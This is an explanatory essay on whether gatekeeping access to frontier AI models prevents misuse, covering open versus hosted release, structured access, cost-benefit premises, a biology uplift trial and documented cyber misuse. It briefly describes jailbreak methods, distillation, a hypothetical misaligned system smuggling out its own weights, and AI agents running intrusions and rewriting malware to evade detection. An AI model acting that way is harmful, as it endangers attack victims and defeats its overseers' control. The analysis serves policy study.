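# Could centralised control of frontier AI distribution prevent misuse, and what would it require?

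## What centralised control of a model's distribution means

Centralised control of frontier AI distribution means that a few companies or governments decide who may use the most capable AI models, and for what. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Supporters of such control mainly want to prevent misuse. They fear that a model good at finding flaws in software, or at explaining how a virus spreads, will help criminals and hostile states as readily as it helps engineers and doctors. Specialists call such capabilities dual-use. Companies that sell access to private models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, gain commercially from centralised control, and publishers of downloadable models lose, so it matters who is making each claim.

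### Weights and who holds them

A model of this kind is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. But the finished weights are computer files that are easy to copy. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, giving it inputs and getting answers back. They can also alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how the model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop declining dangerous requests.

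With hosted access, users send requests over the internet to a model running on servers its provider controls, and they receive only the answers. The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights, so outsiders can use it only through hosted access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual software sense, since their developers withhold the training code and data, but this matters little for misuse because the weights are enough to run and modify the model.

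Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The company planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. While K3 ran only on Moonshot's servers, the company could keep new customers out by refusing subscriptions. Once the weights were published, other organisations would be able to host and modify K3 themselves, and Moonshot would have no technical means of turning their users away.

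While the weights stay on its own servers, a provider can do several things that it gives up by publishing them:

- refuse a request, or hold back an answer, by means of a filter that the user cannot switch off;
- log what each account asks, and look for patterns across many requests;
- limit how much an account may use, and reserve some capabilities for users whose identity or role it has checked (vetted access);
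- update the model or its filters for everyone at once when somebody finds a flaw;
- revoke access, for one user or for all.

The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests and can publish a corrected version later, but users can remove the refusals and ignore the correction. The developer also cannot recall the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that download sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but that copies survive on other people's machines.

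For example, OpenAI (2024) told the US government in a submission that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. That seems right, though OpenAI is an interested party, and a hacker who loses an account with one company can look for another supplier.

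### Safeguards

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping with harm: trained refusals, classifiers, access rules and monitoring. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. One method is to split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Another is to ask in a language that was rare in the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers fix the weaknesses they learn of, but attackers find new ones, so a provider that holds the weights can try to stop misuse but cannot guarantee success.

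The weights also need guarding. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### Misuse, accidents and models acting on their own

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), distinguishes misuse from three other kinds of AI risk: misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The first three kinds differ in who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse, the user does, for instance a hacker who turns a model against critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system does, and it knowingly does something its developer did not intend. In a mistake, nobody means harm. For example, a system that runs a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks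 arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, and no single party could have prevented them.

Control over distribution is aimed at misuse and does much less about other kinds of risk. A carefully vetted, well-intentioned grid operator can still end up with a burnt-out power line. These kinds of risk overlap, however. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights.

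Their definition of misuse counts only harm "against the intent of the developer", so it excludes harm that a developer approves of or commits. A plainer definition is anyone's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Under this definition, a developer's control over access does not stop misuse that the developer allows.

### The range of release options

A model can be distributed in several ways between total secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels, using models released between 2018 and 2022 as examples.

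| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period of months | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use from their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning on the provider's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
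| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

(An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, which clearly fits what developers do. For controlling misuse, though, the most important step in the table is from API access to download, because the weights then leave the provider's hands. Some developers try to keep some control by giving the weights only to approved applicants. Solaiman considered this technically unreliable, because a recipient can pass the files on, but still thought it a useful barrier. Staged release has a similar weakness. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, with the weights to follow,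 but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Releasing a model also doesn't mean everyone can use it, because large models need expensive hardware and some skill to run. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that a convenient interface can make both closed and open-weight models usable by malicious people who know little about computers. Hosted chatbots are the easiest kind of AI for anyone to use, including these people.

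### From GPT-2 to structured access

The modern debate about withholding models goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs, and declined to publish it. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, so it published a much smaller version instead. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

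In May OpenAI called the approach "staged release". It would publish a family of models of increasing size, pausing after each to study the effects, and meanwhile share the larger ones with selected partners. It released a medium-sized version that month and a larger one in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

The full model followed in November. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A survey by its partners at Cornell University also supported publication, because readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. This was an early case of reasoning from marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond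 what people could already do with existing tools.

The apparent lack of misuse is hard to interpret. The delay may have helped, GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or misuse may have gone unseen (OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat). But staged release only delayed OpenAI's loss of control over GPT-2. Once the full weights were out, neither OpenAI nor anyone else could recall them.

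When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and offered the model only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, selling access would pay for its research. Second, the models were so expensive to run that few others could have used them anyway. Third, a hosted model made it easier to respond to misuse, since access to a published one "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications." The safety reason may be sincere, but the commercial reason supports the same policy, so it is difficult for an outsider to tell how much each influenced the decision.

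Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, turned this practice into a theory in *Structured Access* (2022). The aim is to prevent dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while preserving access to those that people can use safely. Under Shevlane's theory, the developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it.

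A developer can restrict use through the software, for example by training a model to refuse some requests, or through procedure, for example by vetting customers and banning those who break its rules. Neither kind of restriction lasts if users can take a copy of the model and retrain it, which is why Shevlane includes the condition on modification. The condition also covers copying. Hosting the model is not enough to satisfy it, because a user who never sees the weights can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, gives the new model some of the original's abilities. Shevlane suggests limiting it with a quota on requests.

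The argument rests on a distinction between a model as information and a model as a tool. Shevlane compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The holder can use those rooms but doesn't get the means to build others like them. Information is harder to share in part like this. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users could do nothing with the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Shevlane also classes the release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure of information, because OpenAI had no control over what people did with the versions it published.

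A developer that hosts a model and keeps the weights to itself can also change its mind later, by withdrawing the model or narrowing what it does. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* invokes the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are already irreversible.

### One developer, one government, or everyone

All of this concerns a company's decisions about its own model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes access tiers run by regulators, observes that the work of Solaiman, Shevlane, and Seger and colleagues has the same focus. But "centralised control" can also have two broader meanings, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

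Under developer control, one company decides who may use its own model. Under national control, a government uses its law to direct the developers within its reach. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. A common regime would bind every developer capable of building frontier models, in every country, whether it hosts them or publishes the weights. No such regime exists, and RUSI described even the companies' own access standards as fragmented and ad hoc.

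Evidence that one of these arrangements works or fails does not show whether the others would. If Anthropic's classifiers caught every dangerous request sent to its models, developer control would work for those models, but anyone refused could still try another company or download an open-weight model. The June order shows that a government can close a hosted model made in its own country, but such an order cannot retrieve weights that a foreign company has already published. Similarly, a leak at one company would not prove that a common regime must fail, though its advocates would have to explain how it would prevent the next leak.

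As of December 2026, American companies host the strongest publicly available models and do not release their weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and months behind. The open-closed lag is the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level that a closed model has already reached. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put this lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

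## The argument for control, premise by premise

The argument for controlling who may use frontier models concludes that control prevents misuse and that its downsides are acceptable. It has five premises. Each can fail separately, and each failure weakens a different part of the conclusion.

1. Access to a frontier model adds materially to the harm that people can do. If it adds nothing, even a perfect gatekeeper has nothing to prevent.
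2. A gatekeeper can separate harmful use from legitimate use. If it can't, control can still stop attackers, but only by refusing everyone who asks about viruses or software flaws, and most of those people mean no harm.
3. The people it refuses cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere. If they can, misuse moves to another supplier and the first one loses sight of it.
4. Everyone whose cooperation the scheme needs will restrict access as well. If one capable developer won't, control works only until that developer's model is good enough for the job.
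5. The harm avoided outweighs the cost. If it doesn't, control may still prevent misuse, but it is a bad bargain.

Substitution and cooperation are separate premises because a hacker's ability to find an equivalent model today depends on which models are already available, while their ability to find one next year depends on decisions that developers such as Moonshot AI have yet to make.

### Preventing, reducing and delaying misuse

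Suppose someone wants to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If a refusal makes them give up for good, control has prevented the crime. If they use a weaker model and attack three companies instead of thirty, control has reduced the harm. If they wait a few months for a good enough open-weight model and then attack all thirty, control has only delayed the harm.

The value of a delay depends on what other people do with the time. Software companies can repair a flaw before an attacker has the means to exploit it, so that the attack fails. A delay is less valuable where defenders have nothing to repair, though the attacker may still lose interest or the police may intervene before the attack.

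In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the standard objection to proposals for slowing AI development in 2023 was to ask what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks there was no good answer then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about making stronger ones safe, but that there is a good answer now. The essay is more about models acting on their own than about misuse, but anyone who restricts access to gain time should be able to answer the same question. If open-weight models trail by about three months, as Raschka estimated for Kimi K3.1 Pro, then restricting access delays anyone willing to wait by only about three months.

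### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the premises interact. Suppose that people are planning 1,000 harmful projects, and that 30% of these need a frontier model. The other 700 go ahead whatever the gatekeeper does. Of the 300, the gate stops 90%, so 270 stop and 30 get through. Of the 270, 40% find a substitute, which is another 108. Control therefore prevents 162 projects, or about one in six of the original thousand:

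1,000 × 0.30 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.40) = 162

The table changes one factor at a time. All its numbers are invented too.

| Case | Need a frontier model | Stopped at the gate | Find a substitute | Projects prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 90% | 40% | 162 |
| Perfect gate | 30% | 100% | 40% | 180 |
| Poor gate | 30% | 50% | 40% | 90 |
| No substitutes | 30% | 90% | 0% | 270 |
| Good substitutes | 30% | 90% | 80% | 54 |
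| Few projects need the model | 10% | 90% | 40% | 54 |
| Most projects need the model | 60% | 90% | 40% | 324 |

Because the factors multiply, halving either the share of projects that need the model or the share that the gate stops would halve the number of projects prevented. But some factors have more room to improve than others. Perfecting the gate would prevent only 18 more projects, since it already stops nine in ten. Halving the share who find a substitute, from 40% to 20%, would prevent 54 more.

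The share of projects that need a frontier model matters most. If that share were ten percentage points higher, control would prevent another 54 projects, compared with 27 if substitution were ten points lower and 18 if the gate stopped ten points more. Whoever runs the gate can't set this share, because it depends on what models can do and what criminals could already do without them. The argument for control therefore depends heavily on the first premise.

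The calculation unrealistically assumes that all projects are equally harmful and all attackers equally resourceful. The more skilled attackers are probably the ones who find a substitute, so the 162 prevented projects will come disproportionately from amateurs. But the projects that need a frontier model may include the most harmful of the thousand. The total also applies to only one point in time. If a developer publishes an equivalent model in the spring, many of the 162 projects will have been only delayed.

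### The trade-off between misuse and use

The example leaves out everyone the gate stops by mistake. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) treats those people as central to the problem. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, a problem the paper calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages. An attacker acquires a capability, uses it and causes harm, and then society responds. Access controls apply at the first stage, when the gatekeeper knows least. A question about how best to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, whereas a court can later look at what the person did. Partly for this reason, societies mostly deal with deliberate harm by limiting the damage and punishing the culprit. Anderljung and Hazell think that restricting a capability makes sense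 where those later measures are too weak, the possible harm is large, and the restriction can be well targeted. They cite nuclear weapons as a case where later measures are too weak, since missiles are so hard to defend against that governments try to limit who has them.

Their test multiplies two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more an intervention reduces misuse than use. (Their prose inverts this ratio, but only the version in their equation works.) Multiplying the two gives the harm avoided divided by the benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the intervention, before counting its running costs.

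Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million legitimate projects use the model alongside the 1,000 harmful ones, and that the average harmful project does 500 times as much damage as the average legitimate one does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.5, meaning that misuse does half as much harm as legitimate use does good, so shutting the model down for everyone would be a mistake. If control prevents 16.2% of the harm, as in the example, and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate projects, none of which finds a substitute, the Targetedness Ratio is 8.1. The product of the two ratios is about 4, so the harm prevented is about four times the benefit lost. If the average harmful project did only 100 times as much damage, the product would be about 0.8, and the benefit lost would exceed the harm prevented.

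The fifth premise is therefore very sensitive to the average harm of a misuse. For biological weapons, that average depends almost entirely on rare catastrophes. These haven't happened, so the available evidence is expert opinion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities at 12% by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A cost-benefit calculation will favour a good deal of restriction if it uses the 12% estimate, but may not if it uses 0.12%.

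### Marginal risk

Whether access "adds materially" to harm depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing technology. Their paper is about open-weight models, but the same comparison applies to hosted ones. Anyone can find dangerous information in a library, so a chatbot's ability to recite some of it is weak evidence that the chatbot adds to the risk.

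*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk and the existing defences, and then presents evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing the model adds. The analyst then judges how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework in 2024 to existing research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

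Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 experiment in which two researchers reversed the scoring of a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, the program had produced a list of over 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built it from public data and software. A list of molecules is far from a weapon, but producing it didn't require a frontier model, so restricting access to frontier models would not have prevented it. Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting such programs, so that fewer people have this capability, but they suspect that checks on who can order dangerous chemicals matter even more.

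One weakness of marginal risk as a guide to policy is that the baseline moves. If each new model is compared only with the best one already available, each may add little risk, and a long series of releases can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing. So a developer who reports a low marginal risk should say what the baseline was and when it was set.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

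The most direct test of the first premise in biology is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks included using a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type commonly used in gene therapy.

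An independent statistician assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Nobody received a protocol or a list of materials, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so answers blocked by classifiers cannot explain the result.

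The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. More of the participants with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further on average through the intermediate steps. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

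These results count against the more dramatic claims about what mid-2025 models could do for a beginner. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks, and both figures were far too high. But Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

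The trial doesn't settle the matter for current models, for several reasons, most obviously the age of the models tested. One of them was Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) places it in the company's weakest class, unable to do expert-level biology, and describes newer models as approaching or exceeding experts at hard scientific tasks. A model that gets the DNA sequences right would remove one of the obstacles that held these novices back, but it would not teach them to keep a cell culture sterile, so we can't assume that better models would let more novices produce viruses.

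The participants also differed from the people a government might worry about most. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so may gain more from the same model than a beginner. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Researchers will have to repeat the experiment with 2026 models, preferably with more people, before a null result from 2025 can reassure anyone about the newer models.

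### What Anthropic concluded about its own models

In the meantime, developers have to decide how to treat each new model. Anthropic sets one threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests for these thresholds would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

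Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5.5 is weaker evidence for the first premise than it may seem. The company says that tests in controlled settings give only ambiguous evidence about dangerous biological use, and that it introduced strong safeguards as a precaution. That is sensible under uncertainty, but a decision to treat the model as dangerous doesn't show how many more people could now make a weapon. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to present its models as both powerful and well guarded.

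### Documented misuse

The evidence from cyberattacks is stronger, because attackers have already used these models against real victims. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation against about thirty targets. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how it worked. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source hacking tools and gave it objectives. Claude then scanned networks, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to move deeper into the victim's systems, without waiting for instructions at each step. People set the strategy and directed the final download of stolen data. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

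Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each for the risk that AI assistance had created. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, and the 832 were selected because Anthropic had enough detail about them. Most of these attackers were still using AI to prepare. Some 69% wanted help developing tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used the model to move through a network they had already entered, as the espionage group did.

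Anthropic published further cases in September 2026, covering December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking group spied on government and military targets, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In another, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. One of the students had interned at a security company, so these were not complete beginners. In a third, a lone French-speaking activist used access keys stolen from paying customers for an entire campaign, breaking into political organisations' systems and taking about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

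None of these cases had a control group. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier, but it can't observe how the same people would have done without Claude. Criminals also stole passwords and extorted companies long before chatbots. Still, in one case agents rewrote malware around the clock, and in another they did nearly all the work of raiding more than 40 companies' accounts in 34 hours. It is hard to argue that a search engine would have helped as much. For cyberattacks, the first premise looks well supported, at least on speed and scale.

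Some of the misuse needed a much less capable model. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude and deceived at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Weaker models can easily write flirtatious messages, and the studio already used another company's small model to suggest replies for its human employees to send. In the worked example, this project would be among the 700 that no frontier gate can stop.

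Anthropic's biology cases are more ambiguous. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026, Associated Press) describes a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, which the company's systems blocked. In another case, a researcher planning work on more dangerous bird flu strains used older, weaker Claude models over several weeks, because the safeguards on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help with data and study design. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic said the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats from Claude's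 help. The cases show that people doing worrying research want frontier models, but they reveal little about how much more harm those people could do with one.

Specialists disagree about terrorism. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according to Juelich (2026) in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. In October, CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* that three in five AI models had failed a safety test by the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism. Both findings concern how models respond to investigators. Juelich also has evidence about terrorists' own use of AI. Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told him in interviews that the group began using AI years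 ago.

The sceptics reply that terrorists rarely lack plans. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated technology, and that many predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) accepts that ordinary attacks deserve more attention and concludes that AI companies should guard against them as seriously as against chemical or biological ones. That may be right, but a focus on ordinary attacks makes control harder to justify on the first premise, because people have long built bombs without AI.

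Much of this disagreement is about what currently holds attackers back. A more capable AI assistant may help them a lot if they lack skill, but it changes little if they lack the will or prefer simple methods. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives an example where skill seems to be the obstacle. Worms are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. Better security has made large worm attacks much harder, and states have carried out the recent ones. GovAI thinks many others would probably launch such attacks if AI made them easier.

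### What providers cannot see

Nearly all the documented cases come from companies reporting on their own customers. Anthropic sees what people ask Claude, and OpenAI saw the state-backed hackers it described in 2024 because they used its models. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google have also published warnings about rivals who copy their models by distillation. But a provider sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own servers. The dating-app studio used models from several developers for separate jobs, and Anthropic had to pass details to the other developers. No provider sees what an attacker does with an open-weight model on their own machine.

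The public record therefore overstates the share of misuse that involves hosted models, and especially Anthropic's, because Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. A developer with no reported cases may have safe customers, or it may not be looking. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, but the reason is unclear. Their safeguards may have kept attackers out, or attackers may have found Opus good enough, in which case the harm came from models that Anthropic was willing to sell more widely.

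### Predictions about the first major attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Juelich, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and others. The paper assumes that a major attack has happened and works back to the mistakes that might have allowed it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions. In Pazzanese's interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defined a major event as one that kills or seriously hurts over 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same figures.

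Casper expects the first such attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. This excludes only well-safeguarded closed models, so the prediction implies that good gatekeeping works on the models it covers. Testing the prediction requires a standard for "poorly safeguarded" that was set before the attack. Otherwise, any closed model that a terrorist manages to use will look poorly safeguarded afterwards.

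## Judging intent from a request alone

The second premise is that a gatekeeper can separate harmful use from legitimate use. The easiest way is to have software check the text of each request, and of the answer the model is about to give, and block whatever looks dangerous. Such a filter works in moments and doesn't require users to prove their identity. But it works only to the extent that harmful and legitimate requests differ in their wording.

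### Content, context and intent

The content of a request is its words and any attached files. The context is who is asking, who has given them permission, and where the answer will go. Intent is what the user means to achieve. A filter has the content, but it has context only if somebody supplies it, and users can lie. The provider cannot observe intent directly, so it has to infer it.

Two people with opposite intentions can easily send the same words.

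| Request | Legitimate sender | Harmful sender | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a way into this company's network | A penetration tester, whom the company pays to attack it | An intruder | The company's permission |
| Write a friendly email asking customers to follow a link by Friday | A marketer | A phisher, who wants the customers' passwords | The page behind the link |
| Explain what these commands did to a server | An analyst investigating a break-in | An attacker checking whether the commands worked | Whose server it is |
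| Suggest why this virus won't grow in our cell culture | A vaccine maker | Someone planning a weapon | What happens to the virus afterwards |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, build a general argument around phishing. A phishing email can read like any ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment or on the web page, and the model that writes the email has access to neither. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails. Similarly, even a model that refused to write anything false could help produce disinformation by accurately summarising news stories for someone who adds the misleading framing later. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where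 attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. They originally gave non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented. A developer can still refuse to generate any nudes, and many do. Narayanan and Kapoor think this tradeoff is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. So a developer doesn't need to know a user's intent if a type of request has few legitimate uses, because refusing everyone does little harm.

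This is also the best reply to their argument. Hardly anyone needs working ransomware for an honest purpose, so a filter can block requests for it without knowing who is asking. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response from May 2024, makes the more modest point that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and objects to blanket statements that rule out either. Given the exceptions, the two essays disagree less than their titles suggest.

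Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about models that mostly produced text. A model acting as an agent has access to more of the context. In the espionage operation of November 2025, Claude carried out much of the intrusion, so it had direct access to evidence of much of the harmful activity. That should make some misuse easier to detect. But an agent working for a hired security tester also exploits flaws and collects passwords, and it still can't determine from the network whether the target has agreed to this.

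### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it judges the intent behind cybersecurity requests. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to selected partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and safety classifiers checked its requests and answers. Anthropic trained those classifiers to distinguish four categories of request.

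| Category | Why it is there | Examples | What Anthropic intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Attackers gain far more from it than defenders | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do it daily, but it can cause great harm | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
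| Low-risk dual use | It helps defence more than attack | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | It has little or no potential for abuse | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

(An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.)

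A request's content comes closest to establishing intent in the prohibited category, but even there it isn't conclusive. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection. It prohibits these techniques anyway because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

In the high-risk category, the content of a request shows very little about intent. "What separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context," Anthropic writes, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Its classifiers could establish neither, so it planned to block both legitimate and harmful users. This admission is notable because Anthropic earns money by serving requests. On the second premise, Anthropic's position was that it could not yet tell the two kinds of user apart for a large part of professional security work.

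Anthropic uses a different test for software flaws. It wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, but to let it find those that many could, because defenders benefit from repairing them. The filter therefore takes marginal risk into account. This rule is sensible but awkward to apply, because the right boundary moves whenever another developer releases a better model, and the wording of a request seldom reveals how hard a flaw will be to find.

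### The safety margin

A classifier makes mistakes near its boundary. If Anthropic put the boundary exactly where harmful requests begin, many of those mistakes would let harmful requests through. Anthropic therefore moves the boundary outwards to also block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

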